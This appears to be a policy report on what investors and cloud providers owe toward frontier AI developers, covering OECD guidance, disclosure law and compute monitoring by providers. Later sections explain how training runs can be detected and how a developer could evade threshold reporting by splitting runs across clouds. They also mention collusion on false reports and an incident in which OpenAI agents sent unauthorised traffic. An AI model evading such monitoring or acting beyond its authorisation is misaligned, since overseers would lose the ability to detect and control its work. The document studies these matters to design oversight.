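| Misses a deadline or refuses to show its evidence | Provide no extra computing power for training, and withhold new investment where the contract allows |
| Restarts the tests without fixing the problem | Suspend all testing and training of the models involved, and inform regulators |
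| Keeps refusing to change, or threatens harm too serious to wait for | Wind down the relationship, with as much notice as is safe for people who depend on the models |

The second row may be the most useful because withholding extra computing power pressures the developer through its future models without disrupting users of its current ones. Threatening to do this is also more believable than threatening to end the whole contract, which would hurt the provider too.

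Ending the relationship could make things worse if the developer moved to a provider that scrutinized it less. The OECD tells companies to consider the harm leaving would do, and often prefers staying if the partner is really improving. It also accepts that there may be no practical way to leave some developers and chipmakers. A company that stays should keep monitoring its partner and revisit the decision, and the OECD suggests it may want to explain publicly why it stayed. But a provider could use this advice to justify staying indefinitely unless there is a deadline for improvement.

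A pension fund that held the same 14% stake but hosted nothing could not switch off any machines, but it could ask for the same plan, tell a regulator if the developer refused, and decline to buy more shares.

### How much of this is binding

The OECD's recommendations to companies are voluntary, though *The OECD’s new responsible AI guidance*, a post on the organisation's AI site, accurately calls them "internationally agreed" and "government-backed". Governments have committed to promoting the Guidelines, which they do mainly through the contact points.

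Any person or organisation can complain about a company to the contact point in a country where the company operates or is based. The software company in the example could therefore complain about the cloud provider as well as the developer. The OECD describes the process as voluntary mediation. The contact point must publish a final statement and may add recommendations, but it can't fine anyone or order compensation. The US contact point, the natural place for a complaint about Amazon or Google, has traditionally not ruled on whether companies broke the Guidelines. Both companies operate in many other countries, so a complainant could file in one of those instead, though contact points usually agree which of them will lead a case.

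A public finding can still embarrass a company, especially a state-owned investor like NBIM. It probably matters less to a company that has no government owner and already faces more serious investigations.

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024 made part of this approach compulsory. Freshfields lists it, along with the EU's AI Act and national supply chain laws, among the binding rules that sit alongside the OECD's text. But the EU cut the directive back before any company had to comply. The European Commission proposed the changes in its Omnibus package in February 2025, and EU governments gave final approval a year later.

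The directive now applies to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in annual turnover, up from the original 1,000 employees and €450 million. It also applies to foreign companies with more than €1.5 billion of turnover in the EU, a threshold that Amazon, Google and Microsoft easily exceed. Companies have until July 2029 to comply. The EU also dropped its common rule on when victims can sue, leaving this to each country's law.

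A bank, insurer or pension fund big enough to be covered by the directive must check its suppliers, but not the companies it lends to or invests in. Most investment funds are outside the directive. In 2024 the EU told the Commission to consider rules for financial services, but the Omnibus removed that requirement. A pension fund in ABP's position would therefore have no duty under the directive to look into a company like POSCO.

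A 14% stake doesn't make a developer the cloud provider's subsidiary. Selling computing power to the developer doesn't seem to create a duty to check it either, because the directive's rules on what happens after a sale cover only the distribution, transport and storage of products. But the directive does cover suppliers, and a provider that resells the developer's models is using the developer as a supplier. Amazon's duty to check Anthropic might therefore come from reselling Anthropic's models, rather than from Amazon's shares or the $100 billion supply contract. Even then, the directive protects only a specified list of human rights and environmental standards. That list might cover the theft of people's private data, but it wouldn't cover the software company's lost sales.

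The OECD's 2023 update takes a much broader view, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Under the update, companies should carry out due diligence on what happens after a sale as well as before it, including harm caused by users. In a later paper, OECD Watch finds that the EU's cuts to its due diligence directive moved it further from the OECD's standards. The directive now covers fewer companies and fewer kinds of harm, and has gaps in the six steps of due diligence. OECD Watch still regards it as an important move towards binding law. For investors in AI developers, though, the directive leaves out nearly everything that the POSCO complaint established.

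### Promises by venture investors

More than 100 venture funds and other technology organisations have signed voluntary commitments on AI, which the non-profit Responsible Innovation Labs published in November 2023 for start-ups and the funds that back them. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the commitments cover governance, openness about how companies build AI, forecasting of risks and benefits, safety testing, and regular improvement. The non-profit also provides instructions for carrying out each commitment.

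Early investors may be well placed to influence a developer's conduct. The OECD points out that such investors help to shape a company's plans, and that annual venture investment in AI grew from about $6.4 billion in 2012 to $147 billion in 2024. A fund that provides a third of a start-up's first money can insist on a safety policy before the start-up has a product. The same fund has much less influence over an established frontier developer that has other investors ready to replace it.

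It's unclear whether the signatories have kept their promises, and the number of signatures doesn't show whether they have. A useful test would be whether any of them has turned down a profitable investment, or delayed a payment, because a company failed a safety check.

In 2021 Amnesty International examined 50 large venture capital firms and three start-up accelerators, and found only one whose human rights checks might have met the UN's standard. This suggests that most of the industry had few such checks in place before the AI commitments were made two years later, though it doesn't show that the signatories broke them.

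Investors in listed and larger technology companies appear to have a somewhat better record. From 2022, a coalition of them approached 44 companies that had no public AI principles. The OECD reports that this helped persuade 14 more companies to publish some, bringing the total to 47 of the 150 companies in a benchmark. Some of the 14 might have done so anyway, since interest in AI was growing quickly. Publishing principles also costs a company much less than delaying a product, so the result is weak evidence that the same investors could persuade a frontier developer to hold back a model.

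## The case for disclosing stakes, contracts and dependence

Outsiders can't tell whether Amazon has a right to hear about Anthropic's important decisions in advance. Supporters of disclosure think lawmakers should settle questions like this first, because it is hard to decide what Amazon owes the public without knowing what Amazon can do.

Disclosure also avoids some of the problems with stronger duties. Amazon could disclose its influence over Anthropic without gaining any more, so the duty wouldn't by itself look like a merger or give an investor a say in safety decisions. Much of this information is already public, but lawmakers wrote most of the existing rules for people who buy shares, who mainly want to know what a stake is worth.

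### What the investors' accounts reveal

A company can account for a minority stake in two main ways. Under the equity method, an investor with significant influence over a company books its share of that company's profit or loss. If OpenAI lost $10 billion in a quarter and Microsoft owned 24% of it, Microsoft would book a loss of about $2.4 billion. An investor without that influence generally books changes in the stake's value, known as fair-value gains or losses.

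Microsoft accounts for its OpenAI stake using the equity method. According to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), Microsoft's stake fell from 25% in June 2026 to 24% in September, and it booked a net gain of $207 million on OpenAI for the quarter. An equity-method investor can also book a gain when the company sells new shares at a high price, so the gain doesn't mean that OpenAI made money.

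A year earlier Microsoft had booked a loss of $3.1 billion. Dividing that by a stake of about 27% suggests that OpenAI lost roughly $11 billion in three months, which OpenAI, as a private company, had no duty to publish. (The estimate is rough, since it ignores tax and Microsoft's exact share that quarter may have been different.)

Microsoft took in $10 billion from OpenAI in the latest quarter, nearly fifty times the gain on its OpenAI shares. It didn't disclose how much was payment for cloud services and how much was its share of OpenAI's sales, which matters for judging its motives. If a safety delay cost OpenAI $5 billion in sales, Microsoft would lose $1 billion at its reported 20% share, but its cloud income might barely change if OpenAI used the same computers for more testing. The payments from OpenAI's sales are also capped, so if Microsoft was going to reach the cap anyway, the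 delay would only postpone the money.

Nolan (2026), in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*, reports that Amazon booked a $16.8 billion gain on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, of which $12.3 billion came from revaluing its stake after a funding round. That round priced Anthropic at $380 billion, and Amazon valued its holdings at $74.2 billion, including $42.2 billion in convertible notes. By June investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion. Amazon didn't publish its percentage ownership, so its stake could only be estimated, at $135 billion to $160 billion. Court documents had revealed Google's stake, roughly 14%.

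The gains then largely disappeared from Amazon's results. Amazon (2026) said its third-quarter net income fell to $20.7 billion mainly because the same quarter of 2025 had included $9.5 billion of gains on Anthropic. The line that had contained those gains was now negative by $1.2 billion, according to Exame's *Amazon tem margem recorde e AWS acelera, mas lucro decepciona* (2026). Nothing suggests that Amazon's influence had shrunk. Investors tend to record gains on a private company when it raises money, so those gains are a poor guide to the investors' power.

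The accounts can also mislead in the other direction, because the same notes can produce a gain for the investor and a loss for the developer. Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic's prospectus lists about $72 billion in changes to the value of various liabilities. He attributes most of the company's reported loss to its notes becoming more valuable as the share price rose, rather than to spending.

An investor's choice of accounting method may reveal more than the amounts it reports. US rules presume significant influence at 20% of the votes, but an investor below that level must consider other signs, including a role in making policy, large dealings between the two companies and reliance on the investor's technology. The last two fit the relationship between a cloud provider and an AI developer fairly well. The test applies more readily to shares than to notes, so part of Amazon's holding may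 fall outside it. Companies usually publish the method they chose but little of their reasoning. Publishing the reasoning would take little extra work, because the accountants have already done the analysis.

### What a listed developer must publish

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft prospectus on 1 June 2026 and announced the filing without giving a price or a number of shares (Anthropic, 2026). While the draft stayed confidential, outsiders learned about some of Anthropic's commitments from other companies. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, an investor newsletter, noted that a SpaceX filing had revealed a reported contract for Anthropic to buy computing power from xAI for $1.25 billion a month. At that rate Anthropic would pay $15 billion a year under a contract it had not yet had to disclose to the public.

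The amended prospectus also disclosed that Amazon holds 33.9% of the non-voting Class N stock and Google holds 31.6%, according to Asianet Newsable. Since Amazon's shares are 14.7% of the whole company, Class N must make up about 43% of Anthropic. Holders other than Amazon and Google therefore own non-voting stock equal to about 15% of the company.

Now that Anthropic is listed, it must publish annual and quarterly reports and announce major new agreements within four business days. It must also file contracts on which its business substantially depends, which should include the largest computing deals. It may black out terms that aren't material and that it treats as confidential. It could therefore black out a right to two weeks' notice of a release, which might matter a lot for safety but hardly affect the share price.

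Anthropic appears to have disclosed more about its strategic investors than the rule on major holders requires. That rule covers anyone with more than 5% of a class of voting securities, and the rule on related-party deals uses the same list of holders. Anthropic could perhaps leave Amazon out of both disclosures in later years. Its accounts would still have to describe material dealings with any company able to significantly influence it. The $100 billion supply contract is therefore unlikely to go undisclosed, but readers might have to look for it in the notes.

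### Why Amazon's stake falls outside the ownership reports

US law has a separate system for warning the market that someone is building a large stake. Anyone who acquires more than 5% of a covered class of shares must file a public report called a Schedule 13D, or the shorter Schedule 13G if they qualify. Schedule 13D covers where the money came from, what the holder plans to do, and any contracts it has about the shares.

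The SEC's *Modernization of Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (2023) shortened the deadlines. A Schedule 13D is now due within five business days, and a holder must report material changes within two. Many institutions, such as pension funds and asset managers, can instead file a Schedule 13G 45 days after the end of the quarter, provided they aren't trying to influence control of the company. (The choice of form therefore affects how hard a fund can press a company.)

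A covered class is generally a voting class. According to a Freewritings.law (2018) summary of a paper by Dov Solomon on shares with weaker voting rights, holders of a non-voting class don't have to file either form for it. Class N shares carry no general vote, so Amazon and Google don't have to report theirs.

Amazon's power to sell its shares is not enough to bring it under the disclosure requirement. Under the federal rule in eCFR's *Determination of beneficial owner*, a person can count as an owner through voting power or investment power, which includes the power to sell. But this rule determines only who owns a share, and the share must still belong to a covered class.

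The convertible notes don't change the answer either. SEC (2017) guidance, which the agency's staff updated in November 2026, treats a holder as owning any covered shares it has the right to acquire within 60 days. A cap on conversion can prevent this, but only if the cap is binding. Amazon's probably isn't, since Amazon "elected not to waive" it, which suggests that it could have. But the notes convert into Class N, so Amazon would not have to file the reports even without the cap.

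This leaves a large gap in disclosure. Amazon owns about 1.9 billion Anthropic shares and would own about 3.5 billion after full conversion. It could waive its cap and acquire the other 1.6 billion, worth around $130 billion at the listing price, without filing either form. An investment fund that bought slightly more than 5% of the Class A shares would have to report.

Investors who already held more than 5% of the Class A stock at the listing must file too, but they have until mid-February 2027 and can use the shorter form without certifying that they don't seek to influence control. SEC staff confirmed in July 2026 that an ordinary swap paying out only in cash doesn't make its buyer an owner, so someone could gain from a rise in Anthropic's shares without appearing in these reports.

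Extending the reports to non-voting shares would be a fairly small change to the law. The reports would then show when Amazon's stake grew and what Amazon planned to do with the shares. They wouldn't necessarily reveal the computing contract, because they cover only contracts about the shares.

### What New York will require

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers ownership. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Registration applies to large frontier developers, which use more than a set amount of computing power to train models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

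The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires a private developer to name everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, or who did so in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer must name only those who own 50% or more.

OpenAI should therefore have to name Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation, and also Amazon if its stake of roughly 5% meets the threshold. Anthropic won't have to name Amazon or Google, though it would have had to name both if it had stayed private for a few more weeks. The legislature may have assumed that stock market rules already reveal every major investor in a listed company, but that isn't true of investors with non-voting shares.

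The duty also falls on the developer, not its investors. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company that only hosts or licenses other companies' models isn't a frontier developer. Google will presumably have to register because it trains Gemini, but it will report its own owners rather than its stakes in other developers.

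It isn't clear whether the public will see the owner lists. The state must publish the names of developers that have filed, without their contact details. The statute doesn't require it to publish the owners, but perhaps it can, since excluding contact details would be odd if the state meant to publish only names. Developers must renew their statements every two years, or sooner after a material change. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the penalty for failing to file or giving false information at $1,000 a day. That comes to $365,000 a year, which is trivial for OpenAI, but the Act also forbids operating a frontier model in New York without a current statement.

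Other states require less disclosure of this kind. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California's law and an Illinois law that also starts in 2027 focus on safety frameworks, incident reports and, in Illinois, independent audits.

| Source of information | Anthropic (listed) | OpenAI (private) |
|---|---|---|
| Prospectus | Gives Amazon's and Google's stakes | None published |
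| Schedules 13D and 13G | Holders of more than 5% of a voting class | None while it has no registered shares |
| New York registration | Owners of 50% or more | Owners of 5% or more, now or in the past five years |
| Investors' accounts | Amazon's gains, in some quarters | Microsoft's stake, revenue and share of results |

### What else holders could publish

A register of stakes would be the easiest measure to add. New York's 5% rule is the nearest model, but a useful register would also cover listed developers and count non-voting shares and convertible notes. A regulator could replace estimates like Siegler's by requiring each holder to update a form every quarter.

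Publishing consultation, veto and exclusivity rights would fill a bigger gap. The FTC needed compulsory orders to learn about many of these rights, and its report created no duty to keep the public informed. In April 2025 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden wrote to Google and Microsoft asking for details of their partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI, mainly because of concerns about competition. Companies can decline to answer such a letter, and at best they answer it once. A standing rule could require each holder to state whether it has a right to be consulted, to be notified, to block a decision or to be the only supplier, and to report any change within a month.

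The third item is the share of a developer's computing power that one holder supplies. Spending commitments don't measure this share, because contracts run for different periods and some of the data centres may not exist yet. Anthropic's commitment to Amazon, for example, is about an eighth of its roughly $800 billion total, but Amazon may supply a different share of its computing power. A developer might also get 40% of its computing power from one shareholder but do 90% of its training there, so losing that supplier could stop work on its next model even though most of its computing power would remain. A good rule would require disclosure of the supplier's share of both total computing power and training, with an estimate of how long it would take to replace the supplier.

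Holders could also publish the safety incidents they were told about. New York will require developers to report critical incidents to the state within 72 hours, but the Act places no such duty on a cloud provider that hears about the same incident. If the provider later had to publish when it learned of an incident and what it did next, it could less easily claim ignorance. The OECD's step on public reporting is similar but does not call for a dated list of incidents.

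As with *Vedanta*, a provider might ask for less information so that it has less to publish. The rule would work better if the holder also had to publish which information rights it had and whether it had used them. If Amazon, for example, were entitled to test results and did not ask for them, it would have to disclose that in its annual report, which would be embarrassing.

The last disclosure is a yearly account of what the holder asked for and what changed. The UK Stewardship Code and the EU's engagement rules set similar reporting expectations, but neither suits a company that invests its own money in a developer and sells it chips. Microsoft's or Amazon's account should include commercial requests as well as safety ones. If a provider asked for one extra safety test and for three launches to be moved earlier, publishing only the safety request would mislead readers.

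### Secrecy, security and vague statements

Companies will object that these contracts contain trade secrets, and some do. The FTC lists discounted computing rates and joint chip design among the things partners share. Publishing prices could also reduce competition, because cloud providers would see what their rivals charge and might stop undercutting one another. But a rule could require a holder to disclose that it has a veto without disclosing what it pays or charges. A rival that learned of the veto might demand the same from its own partner, but that drawback doesn't justify hiding the veto from everyone else.

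New York's rules for developers' safety documents take a sensible approach to redaction. Davis Polk explains that a developer may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Lawmakers could apply the same rule to contracts between developers and their investors.

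The security objection is stronger for incidents and computing than for stakes. Describing an unfixed flaw would help attackers, so a holder should tell a regulator first and publish after the repair. Disclosing exactly which data centre trains which model would also help a hostile government. Ranges would be enough for most purposes. For example, the public can learn that one shareholder supplies more than half of the computing power a developer uses for training without being told where the data centres are.

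A harder problem is that companies may comply with statements too vague to be useful. Mowshowitz describes prospectuses as mostly repetitive boilerplate, and he thinks Anthropic's plays down the danger of its own technology. A cloud provider could write that it "regularly engages with its partners on responsible AI". A more useful disclosure would say that the provider received test results on 3 March, asked for another test, and saw the developer release the model without it. Regulators could encourage such detail by asking for dates, numbers and yes-or-no answers, and by requiring holders to include requests that the developer refused. Companies would still choose their words carefully, but they would find it harder to avoid giving useful information.

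Finally, disclosure may change nothing if no reader can act on it. Anthropic's listing is good evidence for this objection, because demand for the shares was strong even though Anthropic warned of catastrophic risks in the prospectus. Worried shareholders have little power over the company, and the people most exposed to an accident may own no shares. Regulators can act, but they can also demand documents without publishing them, as the FTC did.

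Still, regulators have to know where to look. If published figures showed that one investor's share of a developer's training compute had risen from 30% to 70%, the CMA would have a reason to reopen a case. Anthropic's trustees could compare the requests Amazon disclosed with what management had told the board. Someone harmed by a model could complain to an OECD contact point and cite the record of what a provider knew. All three already have some power but lack information. The same information would probably make little difference to an index fund with 0.01% of the votes.

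## The case for safety checks by cloud providers

Disclosure helps only if someone acts on the information. Some people think the cloud provider should often be the one to act, because it runs the computers. It can see that a training run is under way and can switch off the machines, while a worried shareholder can only ask the developer to stop. If the duty to make safety checks depends on who runs the computers, a provider with no shares in Anthropic would have to make the same checks as Amazon, and a pension fund that owned 14.7% of Anthropic would not have to make any.

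Governments already require some private companies to check their customers. Banks must verify who their customers are and report suspicious payments, and airlines must verify passengers' identities and sometimes refuse to let them board. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar role for companies that supply computing power. The checks would apply only to customers large enough to train or run frontier models, so nearly everyone who rents a server would be exempt.

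### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues give providers four roles.

| Role | What a provider can do without reading the customer's data | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Securing | Guard the buildings, hardware and network well enough to stop most opportunistic thieves | Reliably keep out state-backed hackers, or make up for a customer's own poor security |
| Record-keeping | Log who rented which chips, for how long and how they paid | Record what code or data the customer used |
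| Verifying | Check identities, estimate how much computing a customer used, and probably recognise large training runs | Confirm what data went into a model or whether it passed a safety test |
| Enforcing | Cut off an account or give it fewer chips | Pick out one dangerous model and leave the customer's others running |

Providers already collect most of the information in the middle column, largely to bill accurately and keep their machines working. A customer that gives a false name would still struggle to hide how many chips it rented. It could disguise a training run by changing how the chips work together, though this would probably make the run slower and more expensive.

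Large training runs are fairly distinctive because thousands of chips work at a steady rate for weeks, exchange data with one another in regular patterns and have little contact with the internet. In one set of experiments, software trained on records of more than 3,000 computing jobs distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues warn that the researchers had run most of the jobs themselves, under tidier conditions than those in a commercial data centre. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake could lead to a false report to a regulator.

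The contents of a training run are much better protected. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while the chips process it so that even the provider can't read it (Lu, *Compute Monitoring*, 2025). The same technology might eventually let a developer prove that it ran a particular safety test without revealing the model, but nobody has shown that this works reliably at commercial scale.

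### Finding a run of 10^26 operations

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations. An operation is a single calculation, usually a multiplication or an addition. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a run of that size needs:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

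The run would take 29 days on 100,000 chips, or 2.9 million chip-days. Heim and colleagues assume slower chips and estimate 60,000 of Nvidia's H100s for 90 days, or 5.4 million chip-days. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, the 29-day run would cost about $139 million. Very few customers spend that much in a month, so the provider could identify them from its invoices, and it would have negotiated their contracts long before the run began.

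The purpose of the run is much harder to determine. The same chips could train one model with 10^26 operations or ten models with 10^25 each. A provider could probably tell these cases apart by watching how the chips communicate, but training a model that helps design medicines might look just like training one that helps design a biological weapon. The provider also couldn't tell whether the developer had ignored a failed safety test.

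Some dangerous work also uses too few chips to stand out, since a test of AI agents can go badly wrong on far fewer than it took to train them. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from the company's agents in May 2026 but didn't understand its wider significance until July. A cloud provider would have known less about the test and would probably have done no better.

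Identity checks on customers are most useful against someone who is hiding, such as a foreign military that rents chips through a front company. They add little for Anthropic, since Amazon already knows who Anthropic is. But Amazon could check whether Anthropic was keeping its promises. If Anthropic told a regulator that it had paused training for a month, Amazon could see from its records whether 100,000 chips had kept running. Anthropic might say that it was using them to serve customers, and Amazon could compare that claim with the pattern of activity. Checking promises in this way seems the best use of a provider's position, because the provider does not have to judge whether a model is dangerous.

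### Attempts to make the checks compulsory

The US Department of Commerce proposed compulsory checks in January 2024. According to Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers*, providers would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers, certify each year that they did so, and take responsibility for foreign resellers of their services. They would also have had to report any foreign customer that trained a large model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The report would have included the customer's name, address, source of payment and internet addresses.

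Lu points out that the draft defined these models partly by what they could do, without saying how a provider would know. The industry group i2Coalition proposed in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that providers be allowed to rely on their customers' own certifications. That would cost providers little, but a customer with something to hide could lie. A better rule might let the provider rely on the customer's word about the model's purpose while checking the model's size against the provider's own records.

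The Department of Commerce (2024) based the proposed identity checks on an executive order President Trump signed in January 2021, and the proposed training reports on Biden's order. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports but not for the identity checks. In March 2025, the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the whole rule as proposed but not enacted.

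Even the full rule would not have applied to OpenAI or Anthropic, because it covered only foreign customers. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to American developers, whose models could be just as dangerous.

California's SB 1047 would have covered them. The bill applied to operators of very large computing clusters whenever a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, which meant more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. The operator would have had to:

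- identify the customer and ask about its business purpose
- assess whether it intended to train a covered model
- keep records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request
- be able to shut down promptly all the computing resources the customer was using to train or run models

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be equally dangerous. This is also a fair criticism of checks by cloud providers, since providers are much better at identifying large customers than dangerous ones. The AI safety law that California passed a year later put no similar duties on providers.

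The main bill in Congress is the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department regulate the rental of advanced chips through the cloud. US export controls restrict the sale of these chips to China, but the department doesn't treat renting them through the cloud as an export. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a Senate version in December 2025. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* criticises that version for defining cloud services too narrowly. The bill was still before Congress at the end of July, when the law firm Freshfields published *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

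This bill would allow the department to act but would not require it to. It also aims to keep computing power from foreign adversaries, so it would do little about an American developer that took too many risks. None of these measures currently requires Amazon to check what Anthropic is training.

A law that went further would have to respect the US Constitution, which protects people against unreasonable searches by the government. A company is usually free to look for breaches of its own rules. But if a law forced a provider to search its customers' encrypted data, a court might treat the provider as acting for the government. Lu thinks the government can probably require reports of objective facts, such as how much computing power a run used and how long it lasted. She argues that an order to build decryption tools would probably violate the provider's right to free speech. Developers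 could also consent to closer monitoring in their contracts, if the terms were clear and specific enough.

### What providers can already suspend

Cloud providers can already cut off some customers without a new law. Amazon's standard customer agreement lets it suspend a customer whose use of the service endangers other people's security. Its acceptable-use policy prohibits using its cloud for illegal activity or to encourage violence or other serious harm, and Amazon reserves the right to investigate suspected violations. Google's policy prohibits similar conduct, including spreading viruses.

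Cloud providers have used their power to cut off customers. In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler, saying that it had failed to remove posts that encouraged violence. Parler went offline, and a federal judge refused to order Amazon to resume hosting it.

In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after *The Guardian* reported that the Israeli military was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft said it had reviewed its own business records and had not read the customer's data. Microsoft knew who the customer was and how much storage it used, but it began this review only after journalists reported what the storage was for.

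A provider could use terms like these to stop an AI agent that was attacking another company, but they are much less useful before any harm has happened. Training a very powerful model is legal, and releasing one that did badly on a safety test usually is too. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers add AI safety conditions to their terms so they could act earlier. A developer that spends billions of dollars a year might refuse those conditions or negotiate an exception.

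### When the provider owns part of its customer

Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth roughly $140 billion at the prices in the prospectus. Suppose Amazon could suspend a risky training run for a month, and that this reduced Anthropic's value by 5%. Amazon would lose $7 billion on its shares and notes. It would also lose about $0.8 billion in sales if Anthropic's $100 billion commitment were spread evenly over ten years, though it could rent some of the idle chips to other customers. A provider with no stake in Anthropic would lose only the sales.

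The stake also gives Amazon a reason to prevent an accident. If an accident would halve Anthropic's value, it would cost Amazon $70 billion. As an owner, Amazon would therefore gain from the suspension only if it made the accident at least ten percentage points less likely. If the suspension reduced the risk by nine points, Amazon would do better financially to let the run continue, even if the accident would cost strangers hundreds of billions of dollars. (This leaves out lawsuits and damage to Amazon's reputation, which would make it more careful.)

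Heim and colleagues worry that a provider and a developer with close financial ties would collude on false reports, because both profit from rapid progress. They recommend extra outside scrutiny and protection for whistleblowers. For the longer term, they suggest rules that keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers, possibly enforced through licences. They would also consider using competition law to limit the partnerships that create the strongest incentives to collude.

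A provider might also be too strict. If Google suspended Anthropic's training for a month over a safety concern, its own Gemini models would gain a month on a rival. The evidence would probably be confidential, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether the concern was genuine.

Google's 13.7% stake in Anthropic makes it less tempting for Google to use safety as an excuse to harm the company, because Google would bear part of the loss. A supplier that competes with Anthropic and owns none of it would have less to lose. xAI could be in that position, since it trains its own models and reportedly has a contract to supply Anthropic. A rule limited to providers with large stakes would therefore cover those most likely to be lenient but miss some of those most likely to use safety as an excuse.

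To take the decision away from people who profit from it, a provider could give it to an official whose pay doesn't depend on cloud sales or the value of the stake, and whom the cloud division can't dismiss. But that official would still work for the provider, so an outside panel would be more credible. A panel might take too long if agents were already attacking someone, so the provider could be allowed to suspend the work for three days, and only the panel could extend the suspension. Because the panel would hear every case, it could also notice if a provider treated its partner more gently than the partner's rivals.

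A duty to report to a regulator would leave the provider with less to decide. The provider would state how many chips a developer used, when, and what kind of work they appeared to be used for, and the regulator would choose what to do. Collusion would still be possible but fairly difficult, because the provider's report would have to match the developer's own report, the invoices and the data centre's electricity use, and inspectors could make unannounced visits. The provider would also have less opportunity to harm a rival, because a false report would not in itself stop the rival's work.

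Providers could also make outside supervision a condition of supplying compute, as Rosenbacke and colleagues propose. Before Amazon supplied the chips for a very large run, Anthropic would have to show that an independent supervisor had access to its work and the authority to stop it. Amazon would only have to check that the arrangement existed, as a car rental company checks a customer's driving licence without giving a driving test.

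But somebody has to issue the licence, and no official body yet approves supervisors for AI developers. A provider that imposed the condition alone might also lose the customer to a competitor. Providers that agreed to impose it together could face questions under competition law. The condition would therefore work best as a legal requirement for every provider. Until then, a reporting duty is probably the best of these remedies, because providers already have the information and wouldn't have to judge a company they partly own.

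### Several clouds and private data centres

Anthropic buys computing power from both Amazon and Google, so neither may be able to stop its work alone. If Amazon suspended a training run, Anthropic might move it to Google. The move could take weeks, because the two companies design different chips and software written for one company's chips needs adapting for the other's. That delay might give a regulator time to step in, but it wouldn't stop a determined developer.

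Using several clouds can also hide the size of a training run. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips for ten days at each of three providers in turn. Each provider would see about 3.5 × 10^25 operations, roughly a third of the reporting threshold, but the whole run would exceed it. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to watch the rate of computing as well as the total. A customer using 100,000 chips at once would reach the threshold in 29 days, so a provider could report that customer on the first day.

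They also argue that evasion would become impractical as models grew, because a developer might need more than ten providers to keep each part of a run below the threshold. That is true of a run of 10^27 operations, ten times the threshold, but a run of 1.5 × 10^26 would need only two. A regulator that received reports from every provider could add them up without the providers having to share customer information with one another.

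Private data centres are a bigger gap. Google trains Gemini on its own computers, so it would be checking a training run that it profits from. Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to computing power that a company supplies to itself, and they suggest that regulators may need to inspect these data centres directly. They also mention a register of advanced chips, which would show who owned enough of them to train a frontier model without renting.

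If the law covered only rented computers, Anthropic would face checks that Google didn't, and would have another reason to build its own data centres. Developers might also rent from providers in countries with weaker rules. The United States and its allies could respond by selling the most advanced chips only to countries that carried out similar checks. But Heim and colleagues warn that this could hurt the American chip industry and would work only while those allies led in making the chips.

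## The case for legal duties that grow with influence

A duty to check training runs would apply to every large cloud provider, whether or not it owned part of the developer. Another view is that binding duties should begin at a fairly small ownership stake and increase with the holder's influence. A company that owns a seventh of an AI developer and also supplies its computers has far more power over it than a fund with 0.01% of its shares, so on this view the law should require more of the company.

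Banking law already imposes duties that grow with influence. A failing bank can hurt many people who never bought its shares, so governments regulate its large owners as well as the bank.

Few of these ideas began as proposals about AI. The bank rules are an analogy, and making shareholders pay for harm that a company can't afford is an older proposal about companies in general. Proposals written for AI mostly concern developers. SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, went a little further. It would have required courts to make affiliated companies pay for a developer's violations if they had arranged their corporate structure to avoid liability. Amazon, with a minority stake and no general voting rights, probably wouldn't have counted as an affiliate of Anthropic.

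### How the Fed decides who controls a bank

Under US law, a company controls a bank if it holds 25% of any class of the bank's voting shares, controls the election of most of its directors, or has a "controlling influence" over its management or policies. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, explains in *Control and Divestiture Proceedings* (2020) how it applies the vaguest of these tests, controlling influence. It presumes control when an investor has both a certain number of votes and certain other ties to the bank.

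| Voting shares | Business ties that create a presumption of control | Examples of other ties that do so |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or more | 10% or more of the bank's annual revenue or expenses | A quarter of the board, or a contractual right to block major decisions |
| 10% or more | 5% or more | Dealings that aren't on market terms |
| 15% or more | 2% or more | The investor's representative chairs the board |
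| 25% or more | None needed | None needed |

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's guide *Federal Reserve Adopts Final Rule for Determining Control* (2020) identifies nine kinds of relationship that the rule considers. An investor can contest a preliminary finding of control, apply for approval or offer a plan to end the relationship.

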